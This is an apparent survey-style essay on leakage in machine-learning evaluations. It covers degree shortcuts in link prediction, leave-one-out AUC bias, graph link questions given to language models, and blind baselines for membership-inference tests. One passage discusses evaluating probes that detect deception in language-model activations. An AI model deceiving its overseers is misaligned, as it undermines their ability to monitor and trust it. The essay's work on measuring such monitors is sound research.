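Study bias could even make a high degree a sign that a protein has fewer partners left to discover. Suppose two proteins each have 100 true partners, but researchers have recorded 80 for the first and only 5 for the second. A tester who hides recorded edges at random will, on average, hide 16 times as many from the first protein, so a model that favours it will score well. But the first protein has only 20 partners left to discover and the second has 95, so a laboratory that followed the model's predictions would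 study the wrong protein.

Now suppose that researchers have recorded 20% of each protein's partners. The recorded degrees are still 80 and 5, but the first protein has 320 undiscovered partners and the second only 20, so favouring the first is correct. We cannot determine which case we are in from the recorded graph alone, but we could with a survey that tested pairs regardless of earlier interest in them.

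### Other signals in the negatives

Degree matching leaves other differences between the classes. To avoid labeling real interactions as negatives, protein researchers often paired proteins located in different parts of the cell. According to Bernett and colleagues, *Choosing negative examples for the prediction of protein-protein interactions* (Ben-Hur and Noble, 2006) found that this makes the benchmark task considerably easier than the real one. A model can then score well by predicting where each protein is in the cell.

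Species can cause the same problem. In a database covering many organisms, most recorded interactions join two proteins from the same organism, but a random pair often mixes organisms. *Protein Language Models are Accidental Taxonomists* describes a test for this that uses one set of negatives drawn from all organisms and another in which both proteins in each pair come from the same organism. With either set, each organism appears about equally often among the positives and negatives, so counting organisms would not reveal the clue, which is whether the two proteins share an organism.

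Immune receptor data have a similar problem, besides the dispute over swapped and healthy-donor negatives. A receptor can carry information about the label even when the model isn't given the target. In *ImmSET*, Garcia Noceda, Noakes and colleagues (2026) trained a model on receptors alone, without the peptides (protein fragments) they might recognize. This baseline should have scored at chance on new peptides, but it scored above chance when the new peptide differed from a training peptide by one amino acid. The signal disappeared only when they differed by four.

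Similar peptides often bind similar receptors, so a model that has memorized which receptors were positive in training will recognize many of the positives for a similar new peptide. Garcia Noceda and colleagues now test only on peptides that are at least four changes away from any in the training or validation data. They also draw test negatives only from the held-out targets, so that labels can't leak from the training data.

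### New proteins, new drugs and rare diseases

A model cannot use how often a protein was positive in training if the protein never appeared there. Park and Marcotte proposed reporting results separately for test pairs in which both proteins, one or neither appeared in the training data. Accuracy usually falls as fewer of the pair's proteins appeared in training. Bernett and colleagues divided the proteins into two groups with dissimilar sequences, then trained models on interactions within one group and tested them on interactions within the other. The accuracy of every model they tested fell to chance. These models had learned nothing that applied to unfamiliar proteins, although sequences may still contain useful information.

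Holding out one side of a pair removes degree information for that side only. *MOTIVE* (Arevalo, Su and colleagues, 2024) provides a drug–gene dataset with separate tests for new drugs and new genes. For a new drug, its sampler picks a negative gene uniformly from those with at least one known drug. Genes with many known drugs are therefore still more common among the positives than among the negatives. A model can score higher by favouring these genes, so a test with new drugs still needs a baseline that uses gene degree.

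Brière and colleagues ran similar tests on ShepherdKG. They hid every known use of some drugs, or every known treatment for some diseases, but left those nodes' other edges in place. RESCAL's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.27 to 0.16 for the drugs and to 0.09 for the diseases. RESCAL therefore owed some of its original score to training on other uses of the same drug or other treatments for the same disease, but it could also use the rest of the graph.

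They then tested the models on 829 drug–disease pairs from Orphanet, a database of rare diseases. RESCAL's mean reciprocal rank was at most 0.016, even when they trained it on the splits with hidden drugs or diseases. In the standard setup, RESCAL ranked the right answer in its top ten 3.1% of the time on the Orphanet pairs, compared with 46% in the ordinary test. GCNmax had done almost as well on shuffled BioKG edges as on real ones, and its mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.54 to 0.002 on that graph's Orphanet pairs.

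Lower degree probably explains part of the drop. In ShepherdKG, the drugs in the Orphanet pairs had a median of 529 edges of all types, versus 1,196 for those in the ordinary test. Every model also did better on drugs or diseases with more than ten known indications. But RESCAL scored 0.09 on diseases with no known treatments in training, more than five times its best score on Orphanet, so a lack of known treatments cannot explain the whole gap. Rare diseases may also have less informative connections to genes and symptoms, or Orphanet may record different kinds of treatment.

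Brière and colleagues suggest training on older discoveries and testing on newer ones. This would be closer to real use, but scientists are likely to keep making discoveries about the drugs and diseases they already study most, so a model could still score well by favouring those drugs and diseases.

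## Leave-one-out cross-validation: the deletion effect without a graph

Hiding an edge lowers the degree of both its nodes, which leaves a trace of the edge in the remaining graph. Setting aside one labelled item and training a classifier on the rest leaves a similar trace in the training data, even though there is no graph.

Researchers with only a few dozen labelled examples, such as patients in a small trial, often cannot spare any for a separate test set, so they use cross-validation instead. They split the data into parts called folds, train a model on all the folds but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each fold has been left out once. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single item, so N items require N models, each trained on N − 1 items. AUC cannot be calculated from a single item, so the researchers pool the N predictions and calculate one AUC from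 them.

### One label out of ten

Suppose positives have the label 1 and negatives the label 0, and P of the N items are positive. The average label in the training data is then

(P − 1)/(N − 1) when the held-out item is positive, and

P/(N − 1) when it is negative.

The two averages differ by 1/(N − 1), and the average always moves away from the label of the held-out item. The numbers below are for ten items, five of them positive.

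| Held-out item | Positives left | Negatives left | Training average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4 | 5 | 4/9 |
| Negative | 5 | 4 | 5/9 |

The training average therefore reveals the held-out label. A scorer that ignores the items and outputs minus the training average gives every positive −4/9 and every negative −5/9. It ranks the positive above the negative in all 25 pairs, for an AUC of 1.0. A scorer that outputs the average itself ranks the positive below the negative in every pair, for an AUC of 0.

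This happens even though no item helps train the model that scores it, because each item helps train the models that score the others. When the AUC compares a positive with a negative, the two models that scored them share eight of their nine training items. The model that scores the positive also trains on the negative, and vice versa.

### Scores below chance

In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025) tested the dummy and three ordinary models on random features and random labels, where a fair evaluation should give an AUC of 0.5. The dummy scored 1.0. Logistic regression averaged 0.23, and random forests and a nearest-neighbour method each averaged 0.48.

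The ordinary models score below chance because a model with no useful features tends to predict close to the training average, which is lower when the held-out item is positive. The dummy reverses the sign, so the same leak raises its score. In the ring of nodes described earlier, deletion likewise gave one rule an AUC of 0 and the opposite rule an AUC of 1.0.

In a dataset of 250 items, the shift is only 0.004, but even that can change the order of the scores. Suppose the useless features add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each prediction. Then

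AUC = Φ(−1/((N − 1)σ√2))

With 250 items, the AUC is 0.24 if σ is 0.004 and 0.47 if σ is 0.04. The leak therefore lowers the AUC most for models whose predictions hardly vary. Regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from relying heavily on its features, makes predictions vary less. In the simulations by Austin and colleagues, logistic regression averaged an AUC of 0.48 with the weakest penalty and scored 0 with the strongest penalties.

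In *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018), Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues found a similar pattern for ridge regression, a linear model with such a penalty. On 30 random items, it scored well below chance with 10 features, but the bias disappeared with 1,000, probably because that many features move the predictions much more than one label can. They also point out that the leak could inflate a score. If a useless model outputs 1/p − 1/n, where p and n are the numbers of positives and negatives in its training data, it gives every positive in the ten-item example 0.05 and every negative −0.05.

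Leave-one-out cross-validation can underestimate accuracy too. Kohavi's *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (1995) describes a classifier that always predicts the most common class in its training data. On a dataset with 50 flowers from each of three species, it should be right a third of the time. But holding out a flower leaves 49 of its species and 50 of each of the others, so the classifier always predicts the wrong species.

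With informative features, the effect can be too small to notice. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) reports simulations in which a linear classifier averaged 75.5% accuracy with leave-one-out and 75.3% with ten-fold cross-validation. A reply in *Recent paper*, a thread on the forum of the statistics software Stan, says the bias is smaller for measures that change smoothly with the predicted probability, such as the log score.

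A researcher who doesn't know about the leak could mistake a very low AUC for a real signal with the wrong sign. Reversing the predictions would turn an AUC of 0.23 into 0.77, even though the data contain no signal. *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* (2026) warns that leave-one-out AUCs tend to fall below 0.5 when there is no signal.

### Comparing scores from different folds

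The leak affects the AUC only when researchers compare scores from different models. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* (Parker, Günter and Bedo, 2007) had already shown this. One model scores all the items in a fold, so a shift in its training average doesn't favour either class. Researchers can avoid the bias by calculating an AUC within each fold and averaging the results. They can't do this with leave-one-out, because each fold has only one item.

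Pooling is less harmful when the folds are larger. With random folds of any size, the training average differs between the two classes by 1/(N − 1) on average. But in larger folds it also depends on the other held-out items, and this variation obscures the label of any one item. Austin and colleagues found that in datasets of 250 to 300 items, the dummy's AUC fell from 1.00 with one item left out to an average of 0.55 with 100 left out.

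The leak is stronger when one class is rare. With four items left out, the dummy had an AUC of 0.76 when half the items were positive and 0.88 when 10% were. If positives are rare, the three other items in a positive's fold are usually all negative, so their labels vary less and obscure the positive's own label less. Treating those three items as independent draws gives AUCs of 0.77 and 0.89, close to the measured values.

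The bias can also change which method looks best, because it affects some methods more than others. Parker and colleagues compared several classifiers on simulated data with a real signal, using ten folds and pooled scores. One support vector machine (a classifier that fits a boundary between the classes) appeared worse than another at most class proportions, but was clearly better once they removed the bias. A classifier that assigns each item to the class with the nearest average was unaffected, because it does not use how common each class is.

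### Removing a second item

The remedy is to also remove a random training item from the class opposite the held-out item's. In the ten-item example, every model then trains on four positives and four negatives, so the training average is always 1/2. Parker and colleagues called this balanced leave-one-out cross-validation, and Austin and colleagues call their version rebalanced. On random data, rebalancing brought both the dummy and logistic regression back to about 0.5.

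Austin and colleagues then applied rebalancing to 49 public datasets, each cut to two classes and 50 items. The median AUC of logistic regression rose from 0.74 to 0.81. Several datasets had an AUC of 0 with ordinary leave-one-out, but none was below 0.4 after rebalancing. The true AUCs are unknown, so the increase alone doesn't prove that the new scores are right. The random data are better evidence, because the correct score is known there and rebalancing does not overshoot it.

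The gains were much smaller on published medical models.

| What the model predicts | AUC, leave-one-out | AUC, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Preterm birth | 0.692 | 0.697 |
| Complications of immunotherapy | 0.817 | 0.833 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, gradient boosting | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, XGBoost | 0.796 | 0.817 |

None of these changes would alter a doctor's opinion of the model, but the effect on the choice of settings may matter more. On the immunotherapy data, the penalty that scored best with rebalancing was at least 10,000 times as strong as the one that scored best with ordinary leave-one-out, and the best AUC was 0.845 instead of 0.817. A researcher who tuned the model with ordinary leave-one-out would have chosen too weak a penalty, because the leak lowers the scores of models with strong penalties.

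Rebalancing is unnecessary if the folds can be exactly stratified, with the same number of positives and the same number of negatives in every fold. Leaving out five items at a time works when 20% of the items are positive, because each fold can have exactly one positive. When 10% are positive, some folds have one and others have none, and Austin and colleagues measured AUCs below 0.45 on random data. Software that offers "stratified" folds usually stratifies them only as closely as it can. With 15 positives, 15 negatives and ten folds, each fold has three items and cannot be half positive.

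Another solution, leave-pair-out cross-validation, holds out one positive and one negative together and compares their scores from the same model. Montoya Perez and colleagues found it almost unbiased, but it requires training a model for every such pair, which means 2,500 models for 50 positives and 50 negatives.

A simpler approach is to run ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation and then adjust each prediction for the training average. Austin and colleagues warn in a 2024 preprint that this can inflate the score. A model that copies the label of the nearest training item outputs only 0 or 1, so many predictions tie. The adjustment breaks those ties using the training average, which reveals the held-out label. On random data with very unequal classes, this raised the AUC above 0.8.

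### Which AI evaluations are exposed

This form of the deletion effect does not affect most AI benchmarks, because they run a finished language model on a fixed set of questions without training it. Setting a question aside therefore cannot change the model that answers it. The effect can occur only when an evaluation trains a classifier on some labelled items, tests it on others in small folds without exact stratification, and pools the scores across folds.

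A probe trained on a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text, could easily meet these conditions. Suppose a researcher has 40 transcripts labelled honest or deceptive and holds out one at a time. If the pooled AUC is low, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the activations contain no information about deception, or even that the probe has learned the distinction backwards.

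There appears to be no documented case of an activation probe evaluated in exactly this way. Several recent studies use safer designs:

- *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains deception probes on 80% of a dataset and tests them on the other 20%, so all the test scores come from one model.
- *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) calculates an AUC on each of 50 stratified splits and averages them.
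- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) does leave out one item at a time, but the items are 93 language models, and the aim is to estimate each one's size. Holding out a model ten times the average size lowers the (geometric) average of the others by only 2.5%, while the typical estimate is off by a factor of 1.48.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) comes closer. It uses probes to predict from a model's activations and pools their scores from five folds into one AUC. But even its smallest datasets have 250 questions, or about 50 per fold. On one of these the AUC was 0.88, and an average shift of 0.004 is unlikely to matter there.

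Pooling scores can lower AUC for other reasons too. *Latent Undertow* (2026) held out one whole dataset at a time. A nonlinear probe had an average AUC of 0.844 within the held-out datasets that contained both classes, but pooling its scores gave an AUC of only 0.747. The probe's scores were on different scales across datasets. A change in label balance may have contributed to the drop, but the study doesn't test this.

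The clearest AI example involves repeated attempts at the same problem. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) asks whether the early part of a model's reasoning reveals if the attempt will succeed, or only how hard the problem is. The success rate of the other attempts is one estimate of difficulty that doesn't use an attempt's own result. This is leave-one-out with attempts in place of items. If a model solves a problem in four of eight attempts, each successful attempt gets a score of 3/7 and each failed one 4/7. Successful attempts always score lower than failed attempts at the same problem, so the AUC within any one problem is always 0.

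When a test pools attempts at many problems, the effect is negligible because nearly all comparisons are between attempts at different problems. But when the comparison is made within each problem, a probe would beat this baseline even if its scores were random. Giving every attempt at a problem the same baseline score avoids this, because the ties produce an AUC of 0.5.

Bulut also found a much larger problem with pooled AUCs. A difficulty estimate that ignored the reasoning scored 0.873 on 192,000 attempts by the model DeepSeek-R1, within the range earlier studies had reported for probes. A reconstruction of one such probe scored 0.849 across problems after only four tokens (words or parts of words), but 0.496 at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same problem. The probe separated easy problems from hard ones without predicting which attempts would succeed, like a link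 predictor that has learned only degree.

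## Link questions put to language models

Testers can also pose link prediction questions in words, by giving a language model a description of part of a graph and asking, for example, whether one paper cites another. The pairs still come from a graph, so the selection and deletion effects can both carry over, and the text may leak the answer in new ways.

### Turning a graph into a prompt

The simplest way to put a graph in a prompt is to number the nodes, list their titles, and write each edge as a sentence such as "Node 0 cites Node 3". Most graphs are too large to print in full, so the prompt covers only the part around one node. Other methods train a graph neural network to compress each node into a list of numbers, called a graph token, and insert these tokens among the words of the prompt.

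If the prompt describes the graph in sentences, the program that builds it has to leave out the sentence about the queried pair, or the model can read the answer in the prompt. If the prompt uses graph tokens, the program has to delete the queried edge before the network computes the tokens. It also has to remove mentions of the link from the node descriptions, because a paper's abstract may name a paper it cites.

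### How GraphInfer-Bench builds its link questions

*GRAPHINFER-BENCH* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turns six graphs into 42,000 questions. The nodes are computer science papers, diabetes papers, patents, Amazon products, Wikipedia articles or physics questions, depending on the graph. One of the five tasks is about links, with 1,000 training, 100 validation and 300 test questions for each graph.

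1. Pick a node with at least three incoming edges. Keep up to ten of its neighbours and up to ten neighbours of each of those, for at most 111 nodes.
2. Draw one linked pair and one unlinked pair from these nodes.
3. Print the titles and the edges, then ask whether the two nodes of a pair have an edge, and why.

Drawing the unlinked pair from the same neighbourhood makes the test harder than drawing it from the whole graph, where most random pairs would be about unrelated topics. But Peng and colleagues do not state whether the program removes the queried edge from the printed list. If it doesn't, a model can answer by checking whether the pair is in the list.

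Claude Opus 4.7 answered 119 of 120 link questions correctly, but it identified the subject of a node with a hidden title only 47% of the time. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning answered 94 of the 120 correctly. Peng and colleagues think the link task rewards knowledge of language more than knowledge of the graph's structure. However, a model that found the edge in the list would also score almost perfectly, so the scores don't settle which explanation is right.

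Removing the edge creates a different clue. A node is in the prompt because an edge led to it, so a node with no printed edges has probably lost one. We can calculate the strength of this clue for the largest possible sample, assuming the sample is a tree with one central node, ten neighbours and 100 outer nodes. The tree has 110 edges and 5,995 unlinked pairs. The table gives the AUC of three rules for telling a random edge from a random unlinked pair.

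| Rule | Queried edge printed | Queried edge removed |
|---|---|---|
| The list contains the edge | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One of the two nodes has no printed edges | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Product of the printed degrees | 0.92 | 0.09 |

With the edge removed, a high degree product predicts "no", so a model that learned the opposite rule, answering "yes" when the product is low, would score 0.91. Sharing a neighbour also predicts "no", because linked nodes in a tree never share one, while about 10% of the unlinked pairs do. The real samples probably contain extra edges among the neighbours, which would leave fewer nodes isolated and give some linked pairs common neighbours. The program may also draw its pairs less evenly than this calculation assumes. Both clues could therefore be much weaker in practice, but Peng and colleagues report no baseline that uses only degree or shared neighbours.

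The graph network results weakly suggest that degree matters. GCN answered 84.9% of the link questions correctly, compared with 72.3% for GraphSAGE and 58.8% for GAT. In their usual versions, GraphSAGE and GAT average over a node's neighbours, which mostly hides how many neighbours it has, while GCN's representations depend on that number. But GCN may have done better for unrelated reasons.

The length of a node's description is a less likely shortcut, because the prompts include only titles. Titles could still differ between the classes if they are related to degree. For example, some Amazon products have a placeholder instead of a title, and these products may have unusually few edges. Training a classifier on only the lengths of the two titles would be an easy check, but the paper doesn't include one.

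### Balanced answers and separate splits

Peng and colleagues balanced the answers to the link questions so that about half are "yes". They also removed repeated pairs before splitting the data, so that no test pair is also a training question. Removing the repeats eliminated 97 of 11,735 link questions.

Using equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the more common answer, but it doesn't make the linked pairs resemble the unlinked ones. The standard link prediction procedure also balances them, and a predictor that uses only node degree still scores well on it.

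Separate splits prevent a model from memorizing the answers to test questions. But the same program builds the training and test questions, so any difference between the classes that a model learns in training will also help it on the test.

The check for repeated pairs also covers only the pairs in the questions, not the edges printed as background. All five tasks draw on the same neighbourhoods, and Peng and colleagues fine-tuned some language models on 5,000 prompts per graph. If each prompt about diabetes papers printed even 20 edges, the prompts would contain 100,000 edges, counting repeats, from a graph with only 44,000. Many test edges could therefore appear in the training prompts. The effect may be small, since fine-tuning often trains a model only to produce the answer, not to reproduce the prompt. It cannot affect Claude or GPT-5, which they did not fine-tune.

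The quality checks could also introduce a selection effect. A language model wrote an explanation for each known answer, and two others rejected questions whose explanation was inconsistent or poorly supported. These checks removed about 10% of the link questions, a larger share than for any other task. A citation between two papers with unrelated titles is hard to explain, so the checks may have removed many of the links that are hardest to predict from text. The paper does not break down the rejections by answer.

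### Masking the text in ArtifactLinker

In *ArtifactLinker*, Yu, You and colleagues (2026) tested whether text reveals links. Their graph comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. An edge joins a model to a dataset if someone has reported the model's score on it. They aim to find untested pairs that might set a new record.

A language model summarized the documentation of each model and dataset, leaving out all scores. But if a model's documentation mentions a dataset, someone has probably evaluated the model on it. The team therefore made four versions of the text:

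- Level 0 removes the scores.
- Level 1 also removes the names of datasets.
- Level 2 also removes the type of task.
- Level 3 also removes other identifying names and phrases about leaderboards.

Between levels 1 and 3, the average precision of language models that used the text fell from 0.820 to 0.738, and their Matthews correlation fell from 0.615 to 0.419.

The language models were therefore using some of the masked information, but not all of that information was a shortcut. Developers evaluate translation models on translation datasets, so the type of task is legitimate evidence for a link. Yu and colleagues report no language-model result for level 0, so we don't know how much the dataset names, the most direct clue, helped.

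The average precision of the five graph networks changed by at most 0.018 between levels 1 and 3. That largest change, from 0.227 to 0.209, was probably noise, because the same network had scored 0.210 at level 0. The networks scored between 0.14 and 0.31 across all levels, well below the language models. Yu and colleagues say they tested every method in a task on the same splits and candidate pairs, so these scores should be comparable. About 0.1% of the 5.3 million test pairs were positive, so random guessing would have an average precision of about 0.001.

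This stability suggests that the graph networks don't depend on names in the text, but they could still depend on degree. A popular dataset has edges to many models, and the test compares the hidden edges with every pair that has no recorded evaluation. Degree was so effective in the 90 graphs and on the dark web graph because the negatives there were also random non-edges.

Yu and colleagues report two simple graph methods, but neither can replace a degree baseline. Adamic-Adar, which counts shared neighbours and gives less weight to those with many edges, scored 0.001. The score was low because an evaluation edge always joins a model to a dataset, so the two can share a neighbour only through some other kind of edge. Katz scored 0.221, compared with 0.352 for the best graph network. Nodes with many edges also have many paths between them, so some of Katz's score may come from degree.

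In a second test, the team held out whole models, and the best network's average precision fell from 0.352 to 0.063. The network could no longer use those models' degrees as a clue, but it could still use the datasets' degrees. It also lost some legitimate information about the models, and the drop does not show which loss mattered more.

The graph networks' training negatives could also reveal hidden edges by elimination, because the program draws these negatives only from pairs that are unlinked in every split. If it draws new negatives in each of the 1,500 training passes, each test negative appears in training about 12 times on average, while the hidden edges never appear as negatives. If it draws negatives only once, they cover less than 1% of the unlinked pairs and the effect is negligible. The networks scored modestly, which suggests that they did not memorize many pairs in either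 case.

### Blind baselines in other tests

No published link prediction test for language models appears to report the score of a baseline that uses only node degree, or of a model that sees the possible answers but not the question. Several studies make related comparisons.

Xu, You and Ma (2025), in *When Structure Doesn't Help*, gave language models information about each node's neighbours, either arranged in a fixed tree with marked positions or as an unordered random selection. Across six graphs, the models averaged 81.8% on link prediction with the tree and 83.9% with the unordered selection, so the added structure did not help. But the unordered selection still reveals some of a node's neighbours, so the comparison doesn't show how the models perform without information from the graph. Xu and colleagues also tested models given only a node's own description, but they report those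 results for node classification, not link prediction.

*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) tests link prediction on graphs of assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. A graph model predicted links much better than language models that saw only the text. The paper concludes that connections between nodes provide information that the text does not. That information includes each node's degree (its number of links), so the result doesn't show that the graph model learned which statements belong together.

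In knowledge graphs, the list of candidates may also contain clues. In *Beyond Prefixes* (2025), a language model chooses the missing entity from 20 candidates selected by another trained model. A useful baseline would be the selecting model's own ranking. Another would be how often each candidate occurs with that type of edge, as in the Wikidata test by Douglas and colleagues.

A low score from one blind model doesn't rule out a shortcut that a better-trained model could use. Petkar, K and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?*, used language models that saw only text to test whether classifying nodes requires a graph. Their best text-only model reached 30% accuracy on the citation network Cora, and they concluded that the text was not enough. Xu and colleagues reached 85% on Cora using only the node's own description. The two studies trained their models differently,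 and possibly on different amounts of data.

Another option is to build the control into the test. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) examines how language models compare the numerical properties of two entities, and whether they simply choose the more popular one. It balances the questions so that the more popular entity is correct exactly half the time. A link prediction test could do the same with degree by pairing each positive with a negative, so that the positive has the higher degree product in half of the pairs and the lower one in the other half. Ranking by degree product alone would then be correct for 50% of the pairs.

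Researchers who test language models on graphs check for contamination more often than for leakage from how the pairs were built. *Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs* (2025) compares results on papers from before and after a model's training cutoff. In *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026), Zhang, Peng and colleagues deliberately train language models on recommendation benchmarks. Neither check would detect a difference in node degree between linked and unlinked pairs.

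Without a degree baseline, we can't tell whether these tests contain a shortcut, and a plausible suspicion can be wrong. In their study of scientific claims, Rabby and Auer expected a leak because challenging evidence was concentrated in some papers, so a classifier might learn to recognize the paper. They planned to prevent this by keeping all claims from a paper in the same split. When they compared that split with one grouped only by claim, the AUC differed by 0.0003. They did find a leak from the target edges, which they had not anticipated.

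## Tests of whether a text was in a model's training data

Membership inference means using a trained model to judge whether a given text was in its training data. An author might use it to check whether a company trained on a novel without permission, and a tester might use it to check a benchmark for contamination. Researchers call these methods "attacks" because they first studied them as a threat to privacy.

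Most attacks depend on the fact that training makes a model better at predicting its training texts. The simplest one scores a text by its loss, which is lower the better the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Some texts are easy to predict whether or not they were in the training data, so other attacks adjust for that. Zlib divides the loss by the text's compressed size, and Min-K% uses only the tokens that the model gave the lowest probabilities.

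To evaluate an attack, a tester needs positives, which are texts from the training data (members), and negatives, which are texts from outside it (non-members). As in link prediction, the tester knows some positives but has to find the negatives. Developers often train on nearly everything from a source, so testers have usually used texts that appeared later or came from another source.

Any difference this creates between the classes is a selection effect, not a deletion effect, because training on one text removes nothing from the others. The trace that a text leaves in the model is what the attack should detect, whereas in link prediction a trace of the target edge is a leak.

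### Eight evaluation sets

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) audited eight published evaluation sets in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. Their blind baselines use only the texts, without querying the model, much as an answer-only baseline uses an answer without its question. The scores below are either AUCs or detection rates. A detection rate is the share of members a method flags when it wrongly flags 1% (or 5%) of non-members, so guessing would score 1% (or 5%).

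| Evaluation set | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Event pages from 2023 onwards | Detection at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Articles from before March 2020 | New articles from after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
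| Temporal arXiv | Scientific preprints from before July 2020 | Preprints from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | All preprints up to February 2023 | Preprints from March 2023 | Detection at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against one month | Preprints from February 2023 | Preprints from March 2023 | Detection at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | English captions of web images | Foreign captions in machine translation | Detection at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
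| Gutenberg | Old books that Project Gutenberg added before February 2019 | Old books that it added later | Detection at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The blind baselines are very simple. On WikiMIA, one baseline classifies a text as a member if the latest date in it is before 2023. It detects 52.3% of members, more than the best attack does. On the dataset that compares all preprints with those from one month, a similar rule classifies a paper as a member if it cites nothing from 2022 or later. This rule detects 10.6% of members with no false positives.

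Another baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, which counts how often each word appears in a text and ignores word order. Das and colleagues trained it on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest. It produced the 94.7% on WikiMIA and the 0.914 on BookMIA.

The remaining baseline picks out words or short strings that are much more common among members. Project Gutenberg puts a notice at the front of each book, and the links in that notice changed at some point from ".htm" to ".html". In LAION-MI, some member captions contain characters that the translation program cannot produce, such as a non-breaking space.

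The builders of these last two sets tried to make the classes similar. The Gutenberg books in both classes were first published between 1850 and 1910, and the LAION-MI team selected captions that a classifier found hard to tell apart on average. Matching the averages did not remove the rare features that reveal a text's class, and the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate depends on those features.

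The eight results are not equally strong. On three of the sets, the blind baseline is ahead by less than 0.01 in AUC or by 0.2 percentage points. Researchers built two of those three, the Temporal sets, to demonstrate the effect of a time gap. Das and colleagues also had to rebuild some of the sets that were not public, so the baseline and the attack were scored on slightly different texts there. Their classifiers also learn from labelled examples of both classes, while most attacks do not. But the blind score's distance from chance matters more than which method wins, and that distance is very large on WikiMIA, BookMIA and Gutenberg.

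Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reached the same conclusion independently. Their word classifier had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, where the most informative words were years such as "2014" and "2023". On the Gutenberg books, its AUC was still 0.89 after they cut the first and last tenth of each book to remove the notices. They counted at least ten new attacks evaluated on sets of this kind.

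### What a blind win proves

The best published AUC on WikiMIA is 0.839. This score cannot show that a model reveals its training data, because a method that uses only the dates in the texts could score higher. An attack's results can also depend on dates even if it isn't designed to use them. A model from 2020 is bad at predicting texts about events in 2023, so these texts tend to have a higher loss than older texts, including older texts that were never in its training data.

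The attack may still detect a real trace that training left in the model. Suppose the wording of the texts separates the classes with an AUC of 0.99, the trace separates them with an AUC of 0.60, and the two signals are independent and normally distributed. A method that combined them perfectly would have an AUC of 0.9904, only 0.0004 higher than wording alone, which is too small a gain to notice on this test set.

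Keeping the flawed sets and requiring new attacks to beat the blind baseline is not enough. Meeus and colleagues object that beating a nearly perfect baseline is practically impossible, and that an attack's failure to do so could lead people to conclude wrongly that the model memorises nothing. They also warn that a blind score of 0.5 from a simple classifier does not rule out a subtler difference between members and non-members.

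### Random splits made before training

The clean design sets aside a random portion of the texts before training. Chance then decides which texts the model trains on, so if the model retained nothing from them, no method could score above 0.5 on average. The Pile, a public collection of text, has such a split, and the developers of the open Pythia models used it. Meeus and colleagues' word classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on seven parts of the Pile.

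Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Except on GitHub code, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6. They also built the two Temporal sets and found that attacks scored higher as the time gap between members and non-members grew. The attacks therefore benefited from this shortcut, and most of their success disappeared without it.

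The scores are low partly because developers train a model on most texts only about once, among billions of others. They are also low because held-out texts overlap with the training data, so parts of a held-out text can appear in training. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia texts also occur somewhere in the training data, as do 76.9% of those in the held-out GitHub texts.

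Removing held-out texts that overlap heavily with the training data filters only the negatives. When Duan and colleagues removed every held-out text with more than 20% overlap, the AUC of the word classifier rose to 0.78 on biomedical papers and 0.86 on GitHub. With a milder filter, the classifier stayed near 0.5 on most parts of the Pile but scored 0.68 on GitHub. Four of the five attacks on the largest model scored between 0.66 and 0.69 on GitHub, so their one apparent success may also be a selection effect.

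Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, explain the problem using the example of documents that occur twice. Suppose a benchmark builder holds out 1% of a collection, then removes duplicates within the training portion and removes held-out texts that also occur in training. A text with two copies stays in the held-out portion only if both copies landed there, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The ratio of two-copy texts to single-copy texts is therefore about 50 times as high among members as among non-members. Removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it avoids this problem.

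Outsiders can rarely use a random split on a large commercial model, because the developer has to make the split before training and publish both portions. Most developers don't say what they trained on. According to Meeus and colleagues, no such split is available for GPT-4, Mistral-7B or the Llama 2 and 3 models. Training a large model just to test attacks costs too much.

### How attacks perform on clean tests

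Some researchers have taken a random split from a finished training run. Pythia's developers shuffled the training texts, published the order and saved copies of the model during training. Wang and colleagues chose a copy saved near the end of the first pass through the data, and used texts the model had already trained on as members and texts that came later in the order as non-members. Blind baselines had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly better than chance. The standard errors were about 0.013, so the experiment could have missed a true AUC of 0.52.

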